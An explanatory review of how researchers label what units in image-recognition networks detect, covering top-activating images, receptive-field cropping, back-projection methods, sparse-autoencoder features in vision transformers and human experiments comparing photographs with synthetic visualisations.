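# The reliability of top-activating image patches for labelling what a neural network unit detects

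## What does it mean to label a unit from its top images?

An artificial neural network for recognising images passes pixel values through a series of layers and outputs a score for each category, such as "beagle" or "kitchen". Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies numbers from the layer below by a set of weights, adds up the products, usually replaces a negative total with zero, and outputs the result, which is called its activation for that image. Training adjusts the weights until the final scores are mostly right. Engineers don't assign one unit to wheels and another to fur, so after training, researchers have to work out what each unit detects.

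To label a unit from its top images, a researcher runs a large collection of pictures through the network, picks out the few that activate the unit most strongly, and looks for what they have in common. If the top nine all show dogs, the researcher labels the unit "dog". Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, count this among the two most-used methods of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of research that tries to explain networks by their internal workings. They liken the study of single units to the early neuroscience of vision, when Hubel and Wiesel sorted the cells of a cat's visual cortex into types. The label may only describe the top images, or it may be a theory of what the unit does.

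### From a picture to one number

The networks in this literature are mostly convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position of the image, so each filter produces a grid of activations. Researchers call the filter's output a channel and the grid its activation map. In the network that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, the first layer had 96 channels with maps of 55 by 55 positions, and the last convolutional stage had 256 channels with maps of 6 by 6.

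Usage of the word "unit" varies. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, separate the neuron at a single position from the channel as a whole, while Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, mean the channel when they write "unit". A channel with a 6 by 6 map gives 36 numbers for one picture, and nobody can sort pictures by 36 numbers at once, so the researcher first boils the map down to one. For a channel $c$ and an image $x$, with an activation map $A_c(x)$ of height $H$ and width $W$, the two common summaries are the mean and the maximum:

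$$a_{\text{mean}}(x)=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}A_c(x)_{ij},\qquad a_{\max}(x)=\max_{i,j}A_c(x)_{ij}$$

The choice can change which pictures rank highest. Suppose one picture produces a 9 at a single position and zeros at the other 35, so its maximum is 9 and its mean is 0.25. Another produces a 2 at every position, so its maximum and mean are both 2. The first picture ranks higher by maximum, and the second ranks higher by mean. The mean favours patterns that fill the frame, such as textures. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues used the mean, as did the earlier *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020).

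### The labelling procedure

The probe dataset is the collection of pictures that the researcher searches, which may or may not be the network's own training set. The researcher runs every picture through the network, records the unit's activation for each, and keeps the $k$ pictures with the highest activations. Often the researcher keeps only a crop of each picture, and choosing the crop is a separate problem. There is no formula for the last step, in which a person, or sometimes a program, looks at the $k$ pictures, decides what they share, and writes it down.

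Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, put the search into symbols. Write $\phi(x)$ for the list of activations in a layer, $e_i$ for the vector that picks out the $i$-th unit, and $\mathcal{I}$ for a set of images that the network did not see in training. The researcher inspects images $x'$ that satisfy, or nearly satisfy,

$$x' = \underset{x \in \mathcal{I}}{\arg\max}\ \langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$$

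Under this formula, the top images depend heavily on the probe dataset $\mathcal{I}$, because a picture outside it cannot be a top image, however strongly the unit would respond to it.

Three papers from late 2013 describe the procedure in close to its present form. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013), Girshick and colleagues treated a single unit as if it were an object detector. They computed its activation on about 10 million candidate regions from held-out images, sorted the regions by activation, dropped those that overlapped a higher-scoring one, and displayed the top of the list. They chose not to average the regions, so that a reader could see the different kinds of thing that activate the unit. They wrote that this lets the unit "speak for itself", though a reader still has to interpret the images.

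Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, showed the nine image patches that most strongly activated each channel in a random subset. The patches came from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Beside them they placed pictures made by tracing each activation back through the layers to the pixels that had contributed to it. For one channel in the fifth layer, the nine patches seemed to have little in common, but the traced-back pictures highlighted the grass behind the objects. A reader with only the patches would probably have looked at the foreground and either given up or named the wrong feature.

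Szegedy and colleagues ran their search on handwritten digits and photographs. The top images for one unit were a mixture of 0s, 5s and 6s, and the researchers described the unit as sensitive to a round stroke in the lower part of the digit. The top images for single units shared a meaning, but so did the top images for random combinations of units. The researchers took this as evidence against treating single units as special.

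Zhou and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk label the units. They compared two networks of the same design, one trained on ImageNet's objects and the other on photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and art galleries. Their probe dataset contained about 200,000 images, roughly half scenes and half objects. For each unit, workers saw the 60 top images, masked to show only the region that activated the unit. The workers typed in the common theme they saw, marked the images that did not fit it, and sorted the theme into one of six types, ranging from simple colours and lines to whole scenes. The researchers also planted three images that did not belong, to check that workers were paying attention. A unit's "precision" was the share of images that fitted the worker's theme.

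In the last convolutional stage of the scene network, Zhou and colleagues found 15 units for buildings, 9 for people and 6 for lamps. Each lamp unit preferred a different type of lamp, although the network was trained without lamp labels. They classified 115 of the 256 units in that stage as not detecting objects. In each layer, only about 60% of units reached a precision above 75%, so for roughly 40% of units a worker could not find a theme that covered more than three quarters of the top images. Labelling failed for these units at the easiest stage, which considers only the top 60 images, about 0.03% of the probe dataset.

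### The argument from co-occurrence

Olah and colleagues raised a different worry. Even when the top images agree perfectly, they may not show which feature a unit responds to, because features often occur together in photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a dog's eye, which nearly always appears in a dog's face. The top images will therefore show faces whether the unit responds to the eye alone or to the whole face, and looking at them more closely won't settle which it is. The captions in *Feature Visualization* raise the same question about four real units of GoogLeNet, an image classifier: baseball or stripes, animal faces or snouts, clouds or fluffiness, buildings or sky.

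Their remedy was to generate an image instead of finding one. Feature visualisation starts from random noise and uses calculus to work out whether raising or lowering each pixel's value slightly would increase the unit's activation. It then adjusts all the pixels accordingly and repeats. Each step replaces the image $x$ with $x + \eta\,\nabla_x a(x)$, where $a(x)$ is the activation, $\nabla_x a(x)$ is its gradient with respect to the pixels and $\eta$ is a small step size. Without further constraints, this gradient ascent produces fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but means nothing to a human viewer. Practitioners therefore add regularisers, which are constraints that make the image more natural. Some penalise fine detail, some jitter, rotate and rescale the image slightly at each step so that only robust patterns survive, and some use a separate model of what real photographs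 look like. Olah and colleagues re-expressed the image in a form that makes noise less likely to build up, then optimised it over 2,560 steps, mostly using shifts, rotations and rescaling as regularisers.

The argument for synthetic images is that an image grown from noise should contain only what raises the unit's activation, whereas a photograph contains a whole scene. If the unit responds to the eye and the rest of the face doesn't raise its activation, gradient ascent should not add the rest of the face. On this argument, whatever does appear in the image causes the response and doesn't just appear alongside the cause.

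That argument would hold if only the gradient shaped the picture, but the regularisers shape it too. Olah and colleagues place regularisers on a scale from raw noise to dataset photographs, and acknowledge that moving towards realism brings the misleading correlations back in. They also describe a unit for which a single synthetic image suggested the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When they optimised several images to differ from each other, some had no eyes, and fur texture became the better description. Dataset photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Olah and colleagues also warn that the pressure to make images differ can itself introduce features unrelated to the unit, such as eyes. An eye in a synthetic image is therefore some evidence that the unit responds to eyes, but not proof.

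### Three things a label can claim

Someone who writes "dog face" beside a unit may be claiming any of these:

- Sharing: the top images, or nearly all of them, contain a dog's face.
- Prediction: on images outside the top set, the unit's activation is high when there is a dog's face and low when there is not.
- Causation: the dog's face is what produces the response, so that removing it from a picture, with everything else left alone, lowers the activation, and adding one raises it.

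The label a unit gets from its top images can be far from what it detects. Suppose a unit responds to thin dark lines across a bright background, and the probe dataset is 10,000 holiday photographs. Sailing boats appear in 400 of them, and in 60 of those the rigging stands out against a bright sky, producing activations between 7 and 9. Another 40 photographs, none with a boat, show power lines or bridge cables and produce activations between 5 and 6. Everything else, including the other 340 boats, stays near zero. A researcher who looks at the top nine images sees nine sailing boats and labels the unit "sailing boat".

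The sharing claim is true of all nine top images. But the label predicts strong responses poorly. Someone who used it to pick them out would flag 400 photographs, only 60 of them (15%) correctly, and would miss 40 of the 100 strong responses. The label still has some value on these photographs, since only 0.4% of pictures without a boat strongly activate the unit. That advantage disappears in an archive of city streets, with tram wires overhead and a few boats moored under trees. The causal claim is false. Painting out the hull and sails but leaving the rigging barely changes the activation, while erasing the rigging and leaving the rest of the boat reduces it to nothing. The label "thin dark lines against a bright sky" would have passed all three tests. It was also true of the nine top images, but they gave no reason to prefer it to "sailing boat".

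A label can also predict a unit's response without naming its cause, as with the dog's eye. If every photographed face has a visible eye and every photographed eye is in a face, then "face" predicts the eye unit's response perfectly. The difference between eye and face may not matter to a researcher who only wants to predict activations on ordinary photographs, but it matters to one who wants to know what happens when a hand covers the eye. Conversely, a label can name one cause correctly and fail to predict the unit's other responses. Olah and colleagues show a unit that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. "Cat face" could correctly explain why the cat pictures excite that unit, but it would not lead a viewer to expect the response to cars.

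Different experiments test different claims, and evidence for one claim is easily cited in support of another. The precision that Zhou and colleagues measured concerns sharing, because the workers judged only top images. Szegedy and colleagues stated that inspecting top images does not explain a network's behaviour on the rest of its possible inputs; in other words, sharing does not establish prediction. Borowski and colleagues tested prediction directly by showing people a unit's top images and asking which of two new photographs would excite it more. Zimmermann and colleagues aimed to test causation. They made two versions of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked people which version would keep the activation higher, reasoning that a person who understands a cause can predict the effect of interfering with it.

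By 2026 much of this research had moved from vision networks to language models, and from single neurons to learned features, which are patterns spread over many neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, attributes the move to the fact that many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things. A feature still has an activation for every input, so researchers can rank inputs by activation and name the feature from the top examples, but what those examples share may still differ from what drives the response. The survey sets a much stricter standard for matching a neuron to a concept. A neuron for "blue" should have a high activation whenever the word is "blue" and stay near zero otherwise, and turning it up or down should shift the model's output towards or away from blue things.

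The first two of those conditions are a strict form of the prediction claim. The last is causal, but it is about the neuron's effect on the model's output, while the causal claim about a dog's face is about the picture's effect on the unit. A unit that passes one test may not pass the other. For example, it could respond to fur and nothing else while the later layers give its output no weight.

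## How is the patch cut out, and does it contain what drove the unit?

Most of a top image may have nothing to do with the unit's activation. If a unit responds to lampshades, its top images are photographs of whole living rooms, and a person labelling the unit would do better seeing only the lampshade. Researchers therefore cut out the part they think drove the unit, called the top patch. The crop can be too large, leaving the sofa and curtains as possible explanations, or it can be too small or in the wrong place, cutting out something that contributed to the activation.

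Cropping makes most sense when the researcher ranks images by the unit's maximum activation, because the maximum comes from one position in the activation map and the researcher can look for the pixels that produced it. A mean combines all positions in the map, so if a photograph of gravel ranks high for its overall texture, any small crop leaves out most of what raised the mean.

### The theoretical receptive field

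Only a limited window of pixels can affect a unit at a given position in a convolutional map. This window is called the theoretical receptive field, and the network's architecture determines its size. Each layer $l$ contributes through its kernel size $k_l$, which is the width of its filter, and its stride $s_l$, which is the number of positions the filter moves between outputs. Pooling layers, which shrink a map by, for example, keeping the largest value in each 2 by 2 block, also have a kernel size and a stride.

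Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, work backwards from the unit's own layer $L$, where the field is one position wide ($r_L = 1$), and then solve the recursion for the width in pixels, $r_0$:

$$r_{l-1} = s_l\, r_l + (k_l - s_l), \qquad r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big((k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i\Big)$$

Each layer widens the receptive field by its kernel size minus one, times the product of all earlier strides. The strides multiply because neighbouring positions lie two image pixels apart after one layer with stride 2, and four apart after a second.

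VGG-16, a widely studied image classifier, takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. It has thirteen convolutional layers with 3 by 3 filters and stride 1, arranged in five blocks, and a 2 by 2 pooling layer with stride 2 after each block. The sum goes like this:

| Block | Product of earlier strides | Convolutions add | Field at the block's last convolution | Pooling then adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 | 5 | 1 |
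| 2 | 2 | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 14 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 | 40 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 × 2 × 8 = 48 | 92 | 8 |
| 5 | 16 | 3 × 2 × 16 = 96 | 196 | 16 |

A unit in the last convolution can therefore draw on a square 196 pixels wide, or 77% of the image's area. Cropping a photo of a living room to that square removes only a strip of wall. Crops near the edges are smaller because part of the window falls outside the image. By the same article's formula, position $u$ (counting from 0) in this layer has its centre at pixel $16u + 7.5$. The window of a corner position therefore contains only 106 by 106 real pixels, and the rest are zeros that the network adds as padding. Only the four central positions of the 14 by 14 map have their whole window inside the image.

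Later networks are deeper, and their theoretical receptive fields are larger than their input images. Araujo and colleagues give 483 pixels for ResNet-50 and 1,311 for Inception v3. The theoretical field is the only crop in use that is certain to include everything that affected the unit at that position, but for a late unit it is usually the entire photograph.

### The effective receptive field

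Pixels inside the window differ greatly in how much they affect the unit's activation. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured a pixel's influence by the partial derivative $\partial y/\partial x_{ij}$, the rate at which the activation $y$ changes with the pixel $x_{ij}$. They call the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. It lies around the centre of the window, because central pixels are connected to the unit by far more paths through the layers than corner pixels are.

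In their simplest case, the input is a single row of pixels, and each of $n$ layers adds up pairs of neighbouring values. The influence of pixel $t$ is then the number of routes from it to the unit, the binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{t}$. With ten layers, the window is 11 pixels wide. The middle pixel has 252 routes to the unit and each end pixel has one. The middle five pixels account for 912 of the 1,024 routes, or 89%.

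As layers accumulate, these numbers approach a bell curve. For kernels of width $k$ with equal weights, the curve's standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

which grows with $\sqrt{n}$, while the theoretical width, $n(k-1)+1$, grows with $n$. The share of the window that matters therefore shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. With kernels 3 wide, a band of two standard deviations on either side of the centre covers about half the theoretical width at 10 layers and about a quarter at 40.

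The proof needs assumptions that real networks violate, such as identical weights in every layer. But when Luo and colleagues measured the fields of artificial networks, the share fell as about $n^{-0.43}$, close to the predicted $n^{-0.5}$. They also trained a network to divide street scenes into regions. Its theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, and training widened its effective field from a diameter of about 100 pixels to about 150. A circle 150 pixels across covers about 7% of the theoretical square.

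A 150-pixel crop would be an improvement on a 505-pixel one, but these fields are averages over many inputs, and the region that matters can change from one input to the next. *A General Decoupled Learning Framework for Parameterized Image Operators* (2019) gives an example from a network that smooths photographs. At a strong edge, the effective field stayed small at every smoothing strength. Away from edges, it grew with the strength and lay mostly inside the object's boundary. To find what drove a unit in one photograph, a researcher needs the instance-specific receptive field, which is the region of that photograph where changes measurably affect the activation.

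Papers use receptive-field terms inconsistently. For instance, *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses "effective receptive field" for every pixel that can influence a neuron, which other papers call the theoretical receptive field.

### Covering the image piece by piece

The most direct way to find an instance-specific field is to cover part of the picture and see whether the activation changes. Zhou and colleagues did this for each unit as follows:

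1. They took the unit's top images.
2. They made about 5,000 copies of each image. Each copy had a small random patch, 11 by 11 pixels, pasted over a different place on a grid with steps of 3 pixels.
3. They ran every copy through the network and recorded how far the activation moved from its value on the original.
4. They plotted these changes at the places where the patches had been, which gave a "discrepancy map" of the image.
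5. They shifted each map so that the position of the unit's highest activation lay in the centre, and averaged the maps over the top images.

The map from step 4 belongs to one image. Step 5 turns the collection into one typical field for the unit. Their scene network and object network share a design, so the theoretical fields are the same in both. The widths below are in pixels, with the spread that Zhou and colleagues report:

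| Layer | Theoretical width | Measured, scene network | Measured, object network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pooling | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 |
| Second pooling | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 |
| Third convolution | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 |
| Fourth convolution | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 |
| Last pooling | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 |

The measured width falls from 94% of the theoretical width in the first row to 37% in the last, where the field covers about 14% of the theoretical area. It is reassuring that covering whole patches produces the same pattern that Luo and colleagues derived from small changes to single pixels.

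However, the method can miss what drove the unit. If either of a dog's eyes is enough to excite a unit, the unit still responds when one eye is covered, so the discrepancy map marks neither. An 11-pixel patch is also small compared with a 72-pixel field, so it may never cover enough of a large, repetitive pattern to change the unit's response. The averaging in step 5 can also blur a cause that sits to the left of the unit's position in one image and to the right in another.

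The patch of random pixels also adds hard borders and fine-grained texture to the picture, and a unit that responds to edges may react to those. If clutter suppresses a unit, its activation may fall when the patch covers an empty wall, and the map would then show the wall as important. Zhou and colleagues describe no control for this. One could repeat the procedure with flat grey patches and blurred patches, and trust only the regions that matter with every type of patch. The squares that Zimmermann and colleagues placed over photographs in their experiment with people add the same kind of edge.

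Zhou and colleagues used the measured fields and the units' activation maps to cut segments from the top images, and crowd workers named what they saw in the segments. Among the units with a precision above 75%, those in early layers mostly received labels for simple elements and colours, and labels for objects and scenes became more common in later layers. Part of that trend could come from the cropping. A worker who sees a segment 18 pixels wide can write "blue" or "diagonal line" but can hardly write "kitchen", whatever the unit responds to. Other evidence supports the theory that deeper units detect more complex things, but these labels support it less strongly than they appear to.

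The labels held up when Zhou and colleagues checked them against a separate set of images, 8,220 photographs of scenes in the SUN database in which people had outlined the objects. For many labelled units, the regions where the unit was active closely matched the outlines. Objects with their own units also tended to be the most useful for telling scenes apart (a correlation of 0.84) and, less strongly, the most frequent (0.54). So "lamp" often describes where the unit is active. Neither result can show whether the unit also needed the bedside table next to the lamp, because the active region would match the lamp's outline equally well either way.

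### Cropping by the activation map

Making 5,000 copies of every image is slow, and many researchers use the activation map instead. They stretch the map to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which fills each new pixel with a weighted average of the nearest map values. Then they keep the pixels whose value exceeds a threshold. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, stretch their concept maps this way. They justify the stretching by the local nature of convolutions and prefer it to mappings based on receptive fields, which they think often overestimate the area that matters.

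The method assumes that a position in the map corresponds to the same position in the image. This is right for the centre of the window, as the formula for VGG-16 shows, but the pixels that activated the unit may be elsewhere in the window. In VGG-16's last block, a map cell is 16 pixels wide when scaled up to the image, while its activation can depend on a window 196 pixels wide. Suppose a filter there has all its large weights in its left-hand column. It responds to whatever is one cell to the left, which is 16 pixels away in the image. Three such layers in a row would put the peak 48 pixels to the right of its cause. A tight crop around the peak would then miss the cause, showing, for example, the wall beside a lamp instead of the lamp.

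It's hard to know how often trained networks do this. Lopsided filters surely exist, but the results of Luo and colleagues suggest that influence is usually concentrated around the centre, and the match with the SUN outlines suggests that map-based segments often cover something sensible. Araujo and colleagues point out that when a network's layers branch and rejoin, the branches can be misaligned, so that one map position combines windows with different centres.

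The size of the crop also depends on the chosen threshold. As the threshold is lowered, the crop grows from just the peak to include the context. Changing the threshold doesn't show which of the visible pixels the unit used.

### Projecting the activation back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus instead traced each activation back through the layers with a deconvolutional network. *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018), a survey of visualisation methods, describes the parts of this network. An unpooling step reverses each pooling layer by putting every value back where the maximum came from. A rectifying step sets negative values to zero. A transposed version of the layer's own filters then spreads each value over the positions that had fed into it. Repeating these steps down to the pixels produces a picture the same size as the image, and the researcher can crop to the part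 that lights up.

The procedure is very close to computing a gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) shows that the two are equivalent except at the ReLU, the step in which a unit replaces a negative total with zero. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) compares three rules for passing a signal back through that step. Plain backpropagation blocks the signal wherever the unit's total was negative on the way forward. Deconvolution ignores the forward total and blocks the signal if the signal itself is negative. Guided backpropagation blocks it in either case. With some made-up numbers:

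| Forward total | Returning signal | Plain gradient passes | Deconvolution passes | Guided backpropagation passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Plain gradients give noisy pictures. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation became popular because they give much cleaner ones, in which a viewer can recognise outlines and fur. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that the clean pictures are mostly copies of the input.

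They began with an untrained three-layer network with random weights. They proved that if it has enough filters, guided backpropagation from any class output approximately returns the input image. Deconvolution returns noise in that network, but behaves like guided backpropagation once max-pooling is added, because the record of where each maximum came from carries information about the image. They then took a trained VGG-16 and a photograph of a tabby cat, and traced back from the strongest class output and from several others picked at random. The plain gradient changed greatly from one output to another, but the pictures from guided backpropagation and deconvolution hardly changed. A picture that looks the same whichever output it starts from can't show what is special about that output.

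Nie and colleagues traced class outputs, which depend on the whole image, so their result may not carry over fully to hidden units. A trace from one position of a hidden unit cannot extend beyond the theoretical receptive field, so in early layers it narrows the image down. Zeiler and Fergus's grass example also counts against pure copying, since the foreground objects had plenty of outlines to copy. Still, a researcher who relies on such a picture should trace a few other units from the same position in the same image. If the pictures match, they don't show where to crop for any particular unit.

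### Feeding the crop back alone

Researchers can check a crop made by any method by running it through the network without the rest of the image and dividing the resulting activation by the activation on the full image. If the full image gave 8 and the crop alone gives 7.6, the crop contains nearly everything that drove the unit. It may also contain parts that didn't matter, because the check doesn't show which part of the crop drove the unit. If the crop gives 2, it is missing something that drove the unit in the full image.

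A patch can lose information about scale as well as context. Many networks accept only one input size, so researchers often enlarge the crop to fit. Meynen, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Models by Explaining Their Predictions*, object that the network then receives patterns whose size and aspect ratio differ significantly from anything in its training. Vielhaben and colleagues had raised the same objection to a method that enlarges image segments and pads them with an average value, calling the results artificial and noting that the information about scale is lost.

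Enlarging a patch can distort it substantially. A patch 72 pixels wide, the typical measured field in the last layer that Zhou and colleagues examined, grows by a factor of 3.1 when it fills a 224-pixel input. Stripes 5 pixels apart become about 16 pixels apart, and a unit tuned to the narrow stripes may stop responding even though the crop left nothing out. Enlargement can also increase a unit's response if it turns a faint pattern into one that activates the unit. Neither Meynen and colleagues nor Vielhaben and colleagues measured how much enlargement changes activations, so the objection is a good argument, but its practical importance is unknown.

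Meynen and colleagues avoid enlarging the patches. They compute a heatmap of the regions that matter for the predicted class, score random windows by the heat inside them, and keep the best one. They then set that region of the heatmap to zero so that it isn't picked again, and repeat. Next they black out the chosen patches one by one in the full-size image, until blacking out another hardly changes the class score. This tests whether the patches, at their natural scale, are necessary for the class score, but not whether any single unit depended on them.

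For a single unit, one could keep the crop at its original size and position and replace the rest of the image with flat grey. This preserves the scale, but it adds a rectangular border and surrounds the crop with a blank area, which is rare in photographs. A sensible baseline is a random crop of the same size from the same image, treated the same way. The difference between the two activations measures the chosen region's contribution more fairly than either activation alone.

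The closest evidence from convolutional networks comes from *NeurFlow* (2025), a method for tracing how groups of neurons interact. It uses a sliding window to cut about 2,500 probe images at 100%, 50% and 25% of the original dimensions. Neurons in lower layers often responded most to the small crops, and neurons in higher layers to the large ones. This is consistent with the idea that a small crop contains enough for an early unit but leaves out something that a late unit responds to. However, if the small crops are enlarged before the network processes them, the difference could reflect magnification as well as the amount of context.

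There is also indirect evidence that context affects whole representations. *Object-Centric Cropping for Visual Few-Shot Classification* (2025) cropped images more and more tightly around an object and measured how their representations changed in CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. As the crops tightened, the average representation of each class moved further from its average for the uncropped images. Some units' activations must have changed, but the experiment doesn't show which, or by how much.

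A search found no studies that directly test crops on the units of convolutional networks by comparing a unit's activation on the full image with its activation on the crop alone. This gap is surprising, because many labels rely on such crops and the test would take little compute.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides the image into a grid of small squares and represents each square by a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, self-attention updates each token using information from all the others. After one layer, a token can depend on any part of the image, so its theoretical receptive field is the whole image, and nothing built into the architecture makes it keep representing its own square.

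Researchers usually study these networks through sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network trained to express a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has an activation at every square, so researchers usually highlight the squares where the feature's activation is highest and name what those squares contain.

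Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, tested whether the squares where a feature is most active are the ones that drive it. They trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of a CLIP vision transformer. For each feature, they ranked the squares of an image in two ways: by the feature's activation at each square, and by an attribution method that traces the activation back through the attention layers and divides it among the input squares. They then started from a blank image and inserted the original squares in ranked order, recording how quickly the feature's activation recovered. It recovered considerably faster under the attribution ranking across the layers they tested. The attribution ranking did modestly better even for features that were active in the expected place.

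One feature, named "Despair", had its highest activation on a patch of bare floor, so cropping to that patch would have shown only floor. The attribution pointed to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature was active only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face.

To see how common this is, Han and colleagues went through the first 100 features of each layer by hand and marked those whose most active squares did not match the attribution. There were few before layer 9, and the share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. With only 100 features the true share in that layer could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 22%, and the authors acknowledge that the marking was subjective. So the most active square looks like a reasonable guide for most features, and a badly misleading one for perhaps one in seven in the late layers. The attribution map is itself a kind of back-projection,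 which is why the insertion test matters: it checks the map against what the network does. It still has the weakness of every test on a blank canvas, since the half-filled images look like nothing in the training data. (Han and colleagues call their map an "effective receptive field", but it describes one image, where Luo and colleagues' describes an average.)

Finding the right region isn't enough to establish what a unit detects, because one region has many properties. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows pairs of features that are active on nearly the same images and in the same places but represent different things. In one pair, one feature represents the presence of a pattern and the other represents its density, and no crop could separate the two.

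They also measured how much can be learned about a feature from its top images with the active regions marked. For 1,000 features at a time, they chose pairs of new images that the network represented similarly overall but that differed strongly in the feature's activation. They then asked GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, which image activated the feature more. Guessing would score 50%. On photographs of birds, with features from the vision transformer DINOv3, GPT-5.6-Terra scored 66.3% when given top images with marked regions, and 73.0% when also given images on which the feature was barely active. The pairs were deliberately hard, and people might score higher or lower. The low-activation images helped by showing what a similar picture looks like when the feature is absent, but they added no information about where the feature was active.

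To show the difference directly, Gu and colleagues strengthen or weaken one feature in the network's internal representation, leave the others unchanged, and use a decoder to turn the altered representation back into an image. Adding these reconstructions to the top images raised the score in seven of eight combinations of dataset and network, usually by one to three percentage points. In the eighth, ImageNet with DINOv3, the score fell from 74.7% to 71.4%. The reconstructions depend on the decoder as well as the feature, so either can cause a change in the picture.

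## Do real or synthetic images better help people predict a unit's response?

Borowski and colleagues found that people predicted a unit's response better after studying photographs than after studying synthetic images. The result surprised them, because they had included photographs only as a simple baseline. Olah and colleagues had argued that an image synthesized from noise contains only what activates the unit. If so, synthetic images should have helped people more than photographs, which also contain irrelevant scenery.

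### The forced-choice trial

Borowski and colleagues used InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), trained on ImageNet. It has nine modules in sequence, each with four parallel branches. Three branches use filters of different sizes (1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5), and the fourth uses pooling. A unit in this experiment is one channel of one branch. Its activation is the channel's mean before the ReLU, which can fall well below zero, so the lowest-ranked photographs show what suppresses the unit.

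They ran the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet through the network and ranked them for each unit. A trial then went like this:

1. On the left of the screen, the participant saw nine images that gave the unit very low activations, and on the right nine that gave it very high ones. These reference images were either all photographs or all synthetic.
2. In the middle were two query images, which were always photographs. One came from the bottom of the unit's ranking and the other from near the top.
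3. The participant picked the query that they thought excited the unit strongly, by clicking a number next to it from 1 (not confident) to 3 (very confident). There was no time limit.
4. The screen then showed the correct answer.

The task is a two-alternative forced choice, so someone who guesses is right half the time on average. The synthetic reference images were generated with the method of Olah and colleagues, maximizing the unit's response for the high images and minimizing it for the low ones. An extra term in the optimization increased the variety among the nine images in each group.

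The low query was one of the unit's 20 least activating photographs. The high query ranked between 91st and 110th among the most activating, which is still within the top 0.3% of the collection. (A minor bug had cut the pool of top photographs from 200 to 110.) Borowski and colleagues chose these extremes on purpose, to estimate the best performance that each type of reference could support. Their scores are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a researcher should expect in everyday use.

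### Ten participants, 45 units

Experiment I had ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks. Each judged 45 units under three conditions: with photographs as references, with synthetic images as references, and with no references. Borowski and colleagues picked 36 of the units at random, one from each branch of each module, and chose the other nine because they looked easy to interpret. Different participants saw different photographs for the same unit, so the result did not depend on a few particular photographs.

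Participants chose correctly in 92 ± 2% of trials with photographs and 82 ± 4% with synthetic images. (The ± figures for these human experiments are two standard errors.) Without references they scored close to 50%, so the queries alone weren't enough to identify the answer. When participants were right, they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs, and they chose the highest confidence level much more often.

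The ten-point gap understates the difference, because blind guesses are right half the time. If participants either knew the answer or guessed blindly on each trial, a score of 92% would mean they knew it in 84% of trials, and 82% would mean they knew it in 64%. This conversion is rough because real participants also have partial hunches.

Photographs helped more than synthetic images in most layers and in all four branches, but not for every unit. For one unit, nine of the ten participants were right with photographs and only four with synthetic images. For another unit, it was the other way round. Ten answers per unit is a small sample, but differences that large suggest that each type of image sometimes fails badly. Borowski and colleagues thought the references for the difficult units were too varied, or showed something that didn't match any familiar concept. The easy units had references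 with clear object parts or shapes, such as dogs on one side and humans on the other.

One early unit seemed to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes. This was obvious in the photographs but unclear in the synthetic images, even though optimised images ought to show simple patterns such as stripes well.

### How many references, and for whom?

Experiment II covered 80 units and had 23 participants (10 experts and 13 lay people). Borowski and colleagues varied how many references they showed (one or nine of each kind) and whether they included the low references. They described the high references to the lay people as the "favourite images" of a computer program.

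With a single high-activation image as a reference, participants scored 73 ± 4% if it was a photograph and 64 ± 5% if it was synthetic (the paper's results section gives 64%, but its abstract gives 65%). With nine high-activation and nine low-activation references, they scored 91 ± 3% with photographs and 72 ± 4% with synthetic images. Participants scored higher with photographs in all four arrangements.

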